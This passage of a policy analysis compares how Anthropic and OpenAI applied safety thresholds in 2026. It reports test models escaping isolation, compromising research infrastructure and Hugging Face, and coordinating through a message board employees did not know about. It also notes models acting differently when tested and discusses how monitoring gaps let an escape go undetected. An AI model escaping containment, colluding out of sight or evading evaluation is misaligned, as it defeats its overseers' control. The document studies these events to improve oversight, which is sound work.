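Under a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates that labour would at first have had to become four to nine times as productive to double the pace of progress. The figure might now be about ten times, because researchers have already made some of the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally reported a productivity gain of about 12 times from its internal models. These last two figures are surprisingly close, but both are too rough for a company to safely use in deciding whether it has crossed the threshold.

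The July revision dealt with a different ambiguity, whether AI would cross the threshold by only offsetting a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its previous rate because new ideas were becoming harder to find, but AI kept it steady. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but it would not have accelerated. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might continue at the same speed. The threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI at an ever faster rate. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

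The old upper threshold was simpler in one respect, because it compared current progress with a fixed historical rate. The new version is closer to what worries people about automated research, but it requires Anthropic to estimate what would have happened without AI.

### Six days in November

The August Risk Report was the first to use the July wording. In it, Anthropic concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic was less confident of this than in its previous report. One reason, according to Webull, was that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", so they no longer registered improvements in its models.

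| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report | Not met |
| 2 November | First amendment to the filing for Anthropic's share sale | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review of the Risk Report | Plausibly met by 15 July |
| 5 November | METR's wider assessment | Progress roughly twice as fast since October 2025 |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
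| 10 November | Second amendment to the filing | Met |

METR had seen a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the report's numbers that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

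The two descriptions are equally accurate but give very different impressions. If the threshold is two, a company at 1.97 has not crossed it, but no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. METR was not claiming that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR, like those at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed it.

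The second publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked more broadly at how quickly the company's models were improving. METR examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research and found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration.

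The most specific public figure came from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. It showed progress since October 2025 running 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change in speed. That argument fails when the internal models are included, but outsiders can't normally see those.

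Finding the cause of the faster progress is harder than measuring its speed. The August report had attributed the initial speed-up in 2025 to factors other than AI, but treated AI as a key reason the faster pace continued. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR also wrote that much of the evidence it saw, most of which Anthropic redacted, had several plausible interpretations.

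A small change in the baseline can reverse the answer. METR compared recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, by which time programmers were already using AI. If AI had contributed nothing to progress in that period, progress at 1.9 times the observed rate would be below the threshold. If AI had sped up progress by 10%, the same rate would be about 2.1 times the rate without AI (1.9 × 1.1), which is above the threshold. To tell whether it had crossed the threshold, a company would need to know, to within a few per cent, how much coding assistants contributed to its research two years ago.

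Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This doesn't contradict her colleagues' view about July, because she was writing in November, after nearly four more months of progress. But she also applied the definition differently from anyone who required confident proof of a doubling. An estimate near two, with a range of 1.3 to 3, may be enough to conclude that the threshold has probably been crossed, but it isn't enough to be nearly certain. Anthropic's definition requires only that automation be a plausible cause of the doubling, but it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that progress has doubled.

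### One model, or the whole trend

The system card and the filing can both be true because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's research as a whole. In the card, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its whole research staff, and did not consider the threshold met. In the filing, Anthropic explained that it based its finding on forecasts for future models and the overall pace of its work, not on the abilities of its existing models.

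The automated-research threshold is only partly a capability threshold, because the words "observe or expect" allow a company to cross it without having a model that anyone could test and find to be above the threshold. If progress was 1.9 times its old rate in October and the company confidently forecast 2.3 times by spring, it could declare the threshold met even though no existing model had changed.

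Including expectation is sensible because, by the time benchmark scores show that research has accelerated, researchers have already done the work that produced the better models. In its original filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that such a delay had happened to it before.

But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Zinner observes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them and when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic didn't allow it to publish them. Readers know that the company considers the threshold met, but they can't tell whether it should have said so in August or could reasonably have waited until spring.

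The immediate consequence was the security projects, logging and alignment testing that Anthropic's policy requires at this threshold. Anthropic has to use AI to search its central logs for security threats, misbehaving insiders, and training that conflicts with the published constitution for its models. It must also examine its models' internal workings and test whether its auditing methods can be fooled. Several parts of this work had been on Anthropic's Roadmap since February, including the security projects, the central logs and the red-teaming goal that it met in October.

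It is less clear when the duties attached to particular models begin. Anthropic must get outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one it has concluded "crosses the threshold". It reached no such conclusion about Mythos 5.2, so on a literal reading, a report on that model alone would not need outside review, even though the company has declared the threshold met. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead also covers a highly capable model that it will "imminently" develop, so the promise could take effect before the model exists.

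Anthropic may well take a broader view of its own rules. In the filing, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more reports. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had declared an important safety threshold crossed in a document written mainly for investors.

### Why the cyber threshold was easier to judge

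OpenAI could test Astra on almost exactly the act it was worried about. A model that breaks into a real browser in a sealed laboratory does much the same thing as one that breaks into a stranger's browser, but without hurting anyone. Biologists can't let volunteers build a real weapon, so they must guess how well harmless tasks stand in for dangerous ones. Anthropic's researchers use AI every day for the activity that their threshold concerns, but nobody can run a second copy of the company without AI to compare how fast it goes.

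A successful cyberattack is also easy to recognise. The exploit works if the model's commands run on a computer that should have blocked them, and another tester can repeat it. A doubling of progress is harder to recognise because the measurement depends on the benchmark, the starting date and the models included, so two competent people can look at the same data and disagree about whether it happened.

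Cybersecurity also has the advantage of a steady supply of new test questions. When Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI could build a harder test from flaws disclosed that summer. Anthropic's research tests also became too easy, but it had no replacement as convenient. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure in publicly available models too.

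These advantages apply mainly to showing that a model is dangerous. One working exploit proves that a model can produce it, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July had not been rated Critical, since Astra was the first to receive that rating and was not involved. It is debatable whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target, but the incident is a reason to trust a rating below Critical less than a Critical one.

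Drafters could try to make other thresholds more like this one by defining them as specific tasks that a model can attempt safely and a program can check. That would make disputes easier to settle, at the risk of measuring the wrong thing. A model might complete every research task in a fixed list without speeding up progress, because computing power was the real constraint. It might also fail several of the tasks and still speed up research dramatically by doing the rest very well. Anthropic instead defined its research threshold by the outcome it feared, which is difficult to measure.

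### Would a "strong argument" be easier to judge?

Anthropic says it recommends that developers provide strong arguments partly because it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The biology case seems to support this approach. Nobody could determine whether the models had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could tell that it could no longer argue convincingly that they lacked the ability. Any strong argument that the risk was low would then have to rest on its safeguards, so the company would know to work on those even without resolving the uncertainty.

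But version 2.2 led to the same result. Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, so it protected Opus 4 without knowing whether it needed to. This burden of proof let Anthropic make a decision despite the uncertainty, and a policy can place the same burden on a company whether it uses capability thresholds or standing principles.

Arguments about risk have a clearer advantage over thresholds when a measurement is close to the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed about whether the models could plausibly have crossed the threshold. A company that has to make its case in terms of risk will have practically the same discussion whether the measured factor is 1.97 or 2.03, but if its duties depend on the threshold, that difference may decide whether it has to do anything.

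In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used its models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown how difficult it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could fully automate the work.

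That last criticism looks perceptive after the events of the autumn, and it is evidence that a competent outsider can tell a good argument from a poor one and explain exactly what is wrong with the poor one. But the survey would have been just as unreliable if Anthropic had used it to decide whether it had crossed a threshold. Asking whether the argument is strong, instead of whether the model has crossed, doesn't produce better evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, so most readers couldn't have made the same assessment.

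Reviewing the argument in a Risk Report also involves more than checking a threshold, which requires answering one difficult question. The reviewer has to consider the models' abilities and tendencies, the safeguards, and how these fit together. Mowshowitz had objected that Anthropic would decide for itself what counted as a good argument, but he has since changed his mind about the value of the reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he welcomes the amount of new and sometimes alarming information in the August edition, which he says he had not expected Anthropic to reveal. That edition was also 186 pages long, which limits how many people will check it carefully.

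The nursing-home researchers showed how to test whether assessors applying vague standards agree. Anthropic could give the same unredacted report to two outside teams, have them rate every major claim independently, and publish how often they agreed. Low agreement would show that "strong" meant little more than the opinion of whoever reviewed the report, though high agreement wouldn't prove that the teams were right. Version 3.4 makes this comparison less likely because it lets Anthropic divide a report among reviewers so that only one sees each section.

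Arguments also don't remove the need for triggers. Anthropic still has to decide when outside review becomes compulsory and when its conditional promises to delay apply, and it has tied both to the automated-research threshold, which has been the hardest of the three to apply. The policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties. Anthropic could require outside review whenever staff begin using a new frontier model for research, which the company will always know without having to measure a capability.

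## Surprise: what made companies hold back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models several times in 2026, and their written policies explain only part of what they did. These decisions are the best evidence so far of how well each design works when a danger arises that its drafters didn't list. The table describes four episodes.

| Episode | What the written policy required | What set it off | How long it lasted | What ended it |
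|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Mythos-class models from the public | No delay; the policy had no formal cyber threshold | The models' skill at cyberattacks | April to June | Release of a safer version |
| OpenAI slows training and work on Astra | No pause for a breach; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards | The Hugging Face breach, then signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks for some training; longer for other work | Tighter isolation and wider monitoring |
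| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | No pause for a failure of containment | A research model reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October | A repair and further security tests |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Concern that safety work was falling behind development | Announced 30 November | Still in force in early December |

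### Anthropic's Mythos models

Claude Mythos Preview had stood out in the AI Security Institute's simulated break-ins. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April but kept its Mythos-class models from the general public. In June it released a safer version, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic's policy did not require this delay, because it had no formal threshold for cyberattacks.

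This is a limited point in favour of judgement. Drafters had known for years that AI might help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI already had two cyber thresholds. Anthropic's judgement made up for the lack of a threshold that it could have written, so the episode is weaker evidence about dangers that nobody had foreseen. The company also gave up less than if it had withheld the model from everyone, because its partners could still use it.

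Anthropic withheld the model months before the Hugging Face breach and the public alarm that followed, so it can't have been trying to calm that alarm.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype that was less likely than usual to refuse cyber tasks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also left out the classifiers that normally block high-risk activity, to measure the models' full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

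OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not cover this situation well. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. OpenAI's general promise to minimise risks applies to release, and extends to development only at the Critical level. But these models had no Critical rating and did their damage during internal testing, without any customer using them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes how the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research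 environments and extended its monitoring.

Shepparton News reported that OpenAI would not say when the two-week pause began. If it was over by 18 August, as OpenAI's description implies, it began no later than 4 August. That is at least two days before OpenAI decided, on the night of 6 August, that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The breach is therefore a likelier cause of this pause than the threshold, although early test results on Astra may have contributed.

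The threshold had a clearer effect after 6 August, when OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Axios reported that the framework required a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

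The halt was partial. Some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met the new requirements, but as of 18 August a significant number of other workloads were still waiting. This is arguably consistent with the framework, since OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. But someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 might reasonably have expected all development to stop.

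OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and gave no start date. It first wanted to use smaller runs to assess the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. This condition depends on the strength of the evidence, so it resembles a standing principle more than a threshold.

The August slowdown therefore can't be credited to one design. A threshold prompted action on Astra before OpenAI had proof that the model was Critical. The response to the breach came from managers who decided their existing rules weren't enough.

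### Why monitoring was not running

OpenAI had systems that could monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, but it was not using them on the model behind the breach. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on frontier models that staff were using and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. It considered these the riskiest workloads because they combined strong capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not monitor all other training runs or tests in which a model used tools.

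The problem may have been bigger than one missed warning. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a security conference its agents had cooperated for months before the attack, using a message board that employees didn't know existed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that keeping close watch on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

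Safeguards that depend on the same estimate of a model's capability can all fail together if that estimate is wrong. Suppose that isolation and monitoring each independently stop 90% of attempted escapes. If both are always on, 1% of attempts succeed. But suppose the company uses them only on models it judges dangerous, and it misjudges one dangerous model in ten. Every attempt by a misjudged model succeeds, along with 1% of attempts by the others, so the total rises to 10.9% (10% + 0.9 × 1%). Adding a third safeguard that depended on the same judgement would hardly help, because every attempt by a misjudged model would still succeed, keeping the total at 10% or more.

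This problem is especially awkward for dangerous-capability tests, which a company runs because it doesn't know what the model can do. If the company bases its precautions on an estimate of the model's ability, it is guessing the test's result to decide how safely to run the test.

OpenAI's monitoring rule had the same weakness as the formal thresholds in its framework, though it wasn't one of them. A standing principle wouldn't necessarily have avoided it, because the error was in what people believed about the model. An OpenAI employee writing a safety argument in June might have argued that the prototype was too weak to escape, and the reviewers might have agreed.

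A more reliable remedy is to trigger safeguards with easily observed facts, such as whether a model has tools, instead of estimates of its capability. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended this requirement to all other uses with tools. The first requirement still depends on estimating whether a new model is as capable as Sol. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

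OpenAI estimated that its new, wider monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, though the figure varied a lot between workloads. This expense is the usual argument for tying safeguards to capability, since a company saves money by not monitoring harmless models. But the company has to know which models are harmless, and OpenAI didn't know that in July.

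The new monitoring also has deadlines. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like the old ASL-3 rule, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

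### The September pause

OpenAI's second pause began with a smaller incident on 20 September. A research model that was learning to search for information using a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI explaining that its safety case had relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

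The first assumption proved false, but the second held, since OpenAI's monitors detected the model's access. That is a considerable improvement on July, when no monitor was running.

OpenAI stopped the affected training run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and experts had attacked the system again to look for other gaps. It resumed on 1 October after dealing with the flaw, but didn't claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

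Accounts differ slightly on how long the pause lasted. In November, OpenAI said it began on 20 September. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to Friday, 25 September. If both are right, one run was idle for about eleven days, while the broader pause lasted about six.

The Preparedness Framework didn't require a pause when a network filter failed. The closest written requirement, to pause affected runs, was in OpenAI's safety-case guidelines. OpenAI published those only after it had paused, so managers were working out the rule while applying it.

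This episode is better evidence for safety arguments than for discretion alone. The safety case listed what had to be true for training to be safe, so staff could identify which assumption had failed and what they needed to repair. A capability threshold would have been of little use, because the filter could be faulty without the model gaining any new ability on 20 September. Somebody could still turn this lesson into a simple rule to pause if a model reaches the internet when it shouldn't.

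OpenAI has since done so. EconoTimes reports that its systems automatically pause a research model's work if the model reaches the internet, and that another system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Output from frontier research models also stops if that system becomes unavailable. These rules don't depend on the company having judged the model correctly.

OpenAI also faced other pressures. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that some of its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Condon describes lawmakers and technical experts pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI had a sound safety reason to pause, but it would also have had trouble explaining a decision to continue.

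### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Anthropic had its own incidents over the summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests after staff accidentally gave them internet access. But the company said in August it did not need to pause.

Three months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

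Anthropic had declared less than three weeks earlier that its automated-research threshold had been met, but this did not by itself oblige it to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and as a demonstration of what legislation might require. He hopes to formalise them over time.

The threshold may still have influenced the decision. Because of it, the company had to state publicly that AI was accelerating its research, or soon would, and Amodei's argument for slowing down starts from the same concern. Even without requiring a halt, that announcement could make it harder for executives to carry on as usual. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much it contributed, since Amodei had called for a slower pace before the company made it.

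This pause covers only part of the danger it is meant to address. Withholding a new model from the public prevents customers from misusing it and gives the company more time to test it, but staff may still use the model to build its successor, which is the danger behind the automated-research threshold. OpenAI's pauses covered training and internal testing, where its models had caused trouble. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants the company to slow down enough to proceed safely.

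### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company's main reason was that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds imagined in the framework, which mostly dated from 2023.

OpenAI's other reason matters more for the choice between designs. It wanted the framework to combine safeguards across training and deployment and to account for the environments where models work. The existing thresholds depended mainly on what a model could do, but the danger in July had also depended on where OpenAI was running the models, which protections it had removed and whether anyone was watching.

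OpenAI denied that the changes were simply a reaction to the breach, which is plausible because Astra would have forced some revision anyway. But in response to Astra alone, OpenAI might have only written out the safeguards for Critical models. The breach gave it a reason to change how it handled models below that level during development.

OpenAI appears not to have released a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December. On 28 September, it was still "working on a framework to codify" its new safety documentation, and its November publication described current practice without replacing the old document. In mid-November, OpenAI was still using the old levels, rating GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and Critical for cybersecurity.

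OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, to comply with laws, including the European Union's AI Act. It kept the Preparedness Framework alongside the new document instead of replacing it.

For more than three months, OpenAI's practice has been ahead of its main written policy. This has probably made its models safer than if staff had waited for a new version. It also leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to. They can read about the new monitoring and reviews in a series of posts, but they can't easily tell which practices OpenAI considers binding and which it might drop.

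### Piper Alpha

British regulators faced a similar problem after a much worse surprise. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform operated by the American company Occidental, and killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from one of two pumps for maintenance and fitted a temporary cover. That evening the other pump stopped. The night shift, who didn't know the valve was missing, started the first one, and gas escaped and exploded. The platform's firewalls could resist a fire but not a blast. Within half an hour a pipeline carrying gas from another platform had burst and was feeding the fire.

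Offshore safety rules at the time mostly set detailed requirements for things such as construction, firefighting equipment and lifesaving appliances, and government inspectors checked platforms against them. The rules did not require operators to work out systematically how a leak might escalate and destroy a whole platform. An inspector visited Piper Alpha that June but did not find the serious weaknesses in its permit system, through which the night shift should have learned about the missing valve.

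Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, published his report in 1990 with 106 recommendations. He wanted every operator to submit a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled the hazards that could cause a major accident. The operator would also have to show that workers would have a refuge where they could survive long enough to escape. Regulations would mostly set goals and let operators choose how to meet them. Cullen also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which had an interest in oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Under regulations made in 1992, companies could not operate an installation without a safety case that the regulator had accepted.

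Cullen wanted to keep some detailed rules. In 1989, before he finished his inquiry, the government required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines. Piper Alpha had shown that a burst pipeline could destroy a platform, and a specific rule could deal with that hazard quickly. OpenAI's automatic pause for a model that reaches the internet is the same kind of rule. The broader duty to look for hazards is needed for accidents that haven't happened yet.

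The offshore record since then is encouraging but hard to interpret. No accident on a British installation has killed nearly as many people, but such disasters were rare before 1988 too. If the old rate was one every 20 years, there would be about a 15% chance of going 38 years without another even if nothing had improved. Serious oil and gas leaks are more common, so they are better evidence. They fell substantially over the following two decades, though they rose again in some years. The industry was also installing better equipment and learning from the disaster during that time, so we can't credit the whole fall to safety cases. In 2007 the regulator reported poor maintenance of safety-critical equipment on some platforms, though it had accepted safety cases for all of them.

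The comparison with AI also raises a problem for supporters of discretion. Before the disaster, Occidental had been warned about what a prolonged gas fire could do to the platform, but its managers thought such a fire very unlikely. They were free to do more than the rules required and underestimated the danger, much as OpenAI did with its prototype. Cullen's remedy gave operators more freedom in how they controlled hazards, but it also gave an outside regulator the power to reject their reasoning. OpenAI has adopted something like that freedom without the outside regulator.

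### Would companies hold back in a quieter year?

Supporters of standing principles can find much encouragement in these episodes. Anthropic withheld Mythos and OpenAI stopped work in response to the breach, although written thresholds required neither step. OpenAI's managers also reacted to the July and September incidents without waiting for anyone to amend a document.

But most of these decisions came at a time of unusual alarm. AI companies were disclosing one incident after another, and their leaders were publicly asking for a slower pace. EconoTimes reported that by mid-November California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged escapes by its agents and was asking a court to order safeguards. Under these conditions, holding back protects a company's reputation and legal position as well as the public, so these decisions are weak evidence of what the same executives would do if nobody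 were paying attention and a competitor were about to release a better model.

There is some mixed evidence on whether companies hold back without a recent incident. Shepparton News called the August pause unusual for OpenAI, which had greatly sped up its vetting of new models over the previous few years as competition intensified. Anthropic's decision about Mythos suggests that a company can hold back without such a prompt, since it came before the summer's incidents. But that is one decision by a company that wants to be known for caution, and it doesn't tell us much about companies that care less about that reputation.

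Companies had also acted on thresholds before the alarm. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, though no accident had prompted it. The next month OpenAI described how it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology, which it later cited as a precedent for its treatment of Astra. In both cases people inside the company could point to a published commitment that would soon apply. When a company relies on discretion, they have no such date or level to point to and have to persuade their colleagues each time.

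Counting only the pauses could also mislead us, because a company that considers holding back a model and decides against it usually has no reason to announce this. If executives chose caution in four cases and speed in forty, the public might hear only about the four. The known pauses were also fairly short. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays", but a two-week pause is a much easier test than a year-long one.

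The companies seem reluctant to rely on their own discretion. Amodei wants legislation, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself. OpenAI supports international standards for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Their main concern may be competition, but these rules would also protect the public from a company that became complacent.

The breach fell outside OpenAI's thresholds, so the year's experience supports keeping some room for judgement, but it gives less support to relying on judgement alone. Rules that stop work after an observable event, such as an escape or a failed monitor, would have covered more of this year's surprises than capability thresholds did. They would also still apply after public attention moved on, provided the company left them in place.

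## Gaming: how each kind of commitment can be met in form only

A company can evade the purpose of a commitment without changing its wording. It can leave a capability threshold as written but never find that a model has crossed it. If the commitment is a duty to argue well, the company can keep that duty and judge its own argument.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that risk assessment under the company's old policy had become subject to "distortive pressures". Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the two highest thresholds could greatly damage the company, because the policy would then require it to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky saw little public benefit in such a pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

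He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. He was arguing for a change he had wanted for a year, and he gives no example of a judgement that the pressure affected. But such pressure is awkward for an employee to admit, and it would be surprising if a company facing such a penalty had felt none.

Karnofsky's remedy was to reduce the penalty. A Risk Report only has to describe the current level of risk, whatever that is. He expects its writers to find it easier to be honest when no conclusion automatically brings severe consequences. He thought the old policy would have forced them to argue constantly that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards met the requirements.

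Critics can accept his whole account and still conclude that an outside body should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The pressure arose because the people who would bear the consequences of a finding were also the people making it. If an outside body made the finding, Anthropic's leaders could still dread the answer, but they couldn't change it. Criminal courts use both remedies, giving shorter sentences to defendants who plead guilty and leaving the verdict to a judge or jury.

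### When it pays to declare a crossing

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model has crossed a capability threshold. Declaring this would cost the company 100 units, mostly in delays and new safeguards. If it says nothing and the model has crossed, there is a 20% chance that somebody finds out, which would cost it 400 units in lawsuits and lost trust. The expected penalty for silence is 40 units (0.5 × 0.2 × 400), less than the cost of declaring, so a company that counts only its own costs will say nothing.

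| | Cost of declaring | Chance of exposure | Expected penalty for silence | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20% | 40 | Stays silent |
| Lower stakes | 30 | 20% | 40 | Declares |
| Better detection | 100 | 60% | 120 | Declares |

Cutting the cost of declaring that a model has crossed a threshold to 30 leads the company to declare it. But most of the original cost of 100 came from the delay and safeguards that protected the public, so the company tells the truth largely because it no longer has to do much in response. Better detection also leads the company to declare the crossing, but the company still has to provide the full protection.

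At the starting point, the company would stay silent even if it were certain that the model had crossed, because the expected penalty would be only 80. With the lower stakes, it would declare only if it thought a crossing was at least 37.5% likely. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was much stricter, requiring the company to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Suppose a company can't rule out a crossing that it considers 10% likely, and it loses 100 by declaring. Even if exposure were certain, the penalty would have to reach 1,000 to remove the advantage of staying silent.

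Real companies don't behave quite like this. Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 without being sure that it had to, so conscience and reputation clearly matter. Karnofsky was also describing pressure on people's judgement, not a plan to conceal. But that pressure can lower the 50% estimate. If executives who dread the answer persuade themselves that the chance is only 20%, the expected penalty falls to 16, and the company stays silent even when declaring costs 30.

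What Anthropic has done since it lowered the stakes in February somewhat supports Karnofsky's view. In August it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an unreleased internal model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In November it declared that it had met its automated-research threshold, which obliged it to do more safety work but not to stop.

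Detection had also improved by then, because METR published its assessment of the company's acceleration five days before that declaration. Anthropic made the declaration in a filing for a share sale, and investors can sue a company that hides important facts from them, so the penalty for silence was probably higher there than in any other document Anthropic published this year. Nobody can say how much of the candour came from lower stakes and how much from the greater risk of being caught.

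Lower stakes didn't produce complete candour either. As Brinsa noted, the admission that AI might already have doubled the pace of Anthropic's research appeared only in the private version of the August report. Publishing it seems unlikely to have revealed any technical secret.

### Satisfying the wording of a threshold

A company that wants to stay below a threshold can give the model poor tools, ask it badly worded questions or end the tests early, and then truthfully report a low score. This is easier than hiding a result. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so even an honest company can get a falsely reassuring result.

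After a company declares that a threshold has been crossed, it can meet the resulting duty only in form. Karnofsky warned that when people who must implement a safeguard find it unreasonable, they may work hard to satisfy its letter and neglect its spirit. A good way to look for this is to check where the safeguard applies, because a company can truthfully say that a protection is active without saying where it is switched off.

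Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had such a gap, though nothing suggests that the company created it on purpose. It announced the filters in May 2025 as the main defence required by ASL-3, but until April 2026 they did not run on contractors' conversations with the models. The Next Web puts the number at 133 million. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, but the threshold concerned anyone with basic technical training, and some contractors must have had that. During those eleven months, outsiders who checked whether Anthropic had activated ASL-3 would have found that it had.

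Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in the August Risk Report, about four months after the gap had closed. The disclosure is a point in favour of regular, broad reporting, since a company that has to describe its safeguards in detail is more likely to notice and admit where they don't apply.

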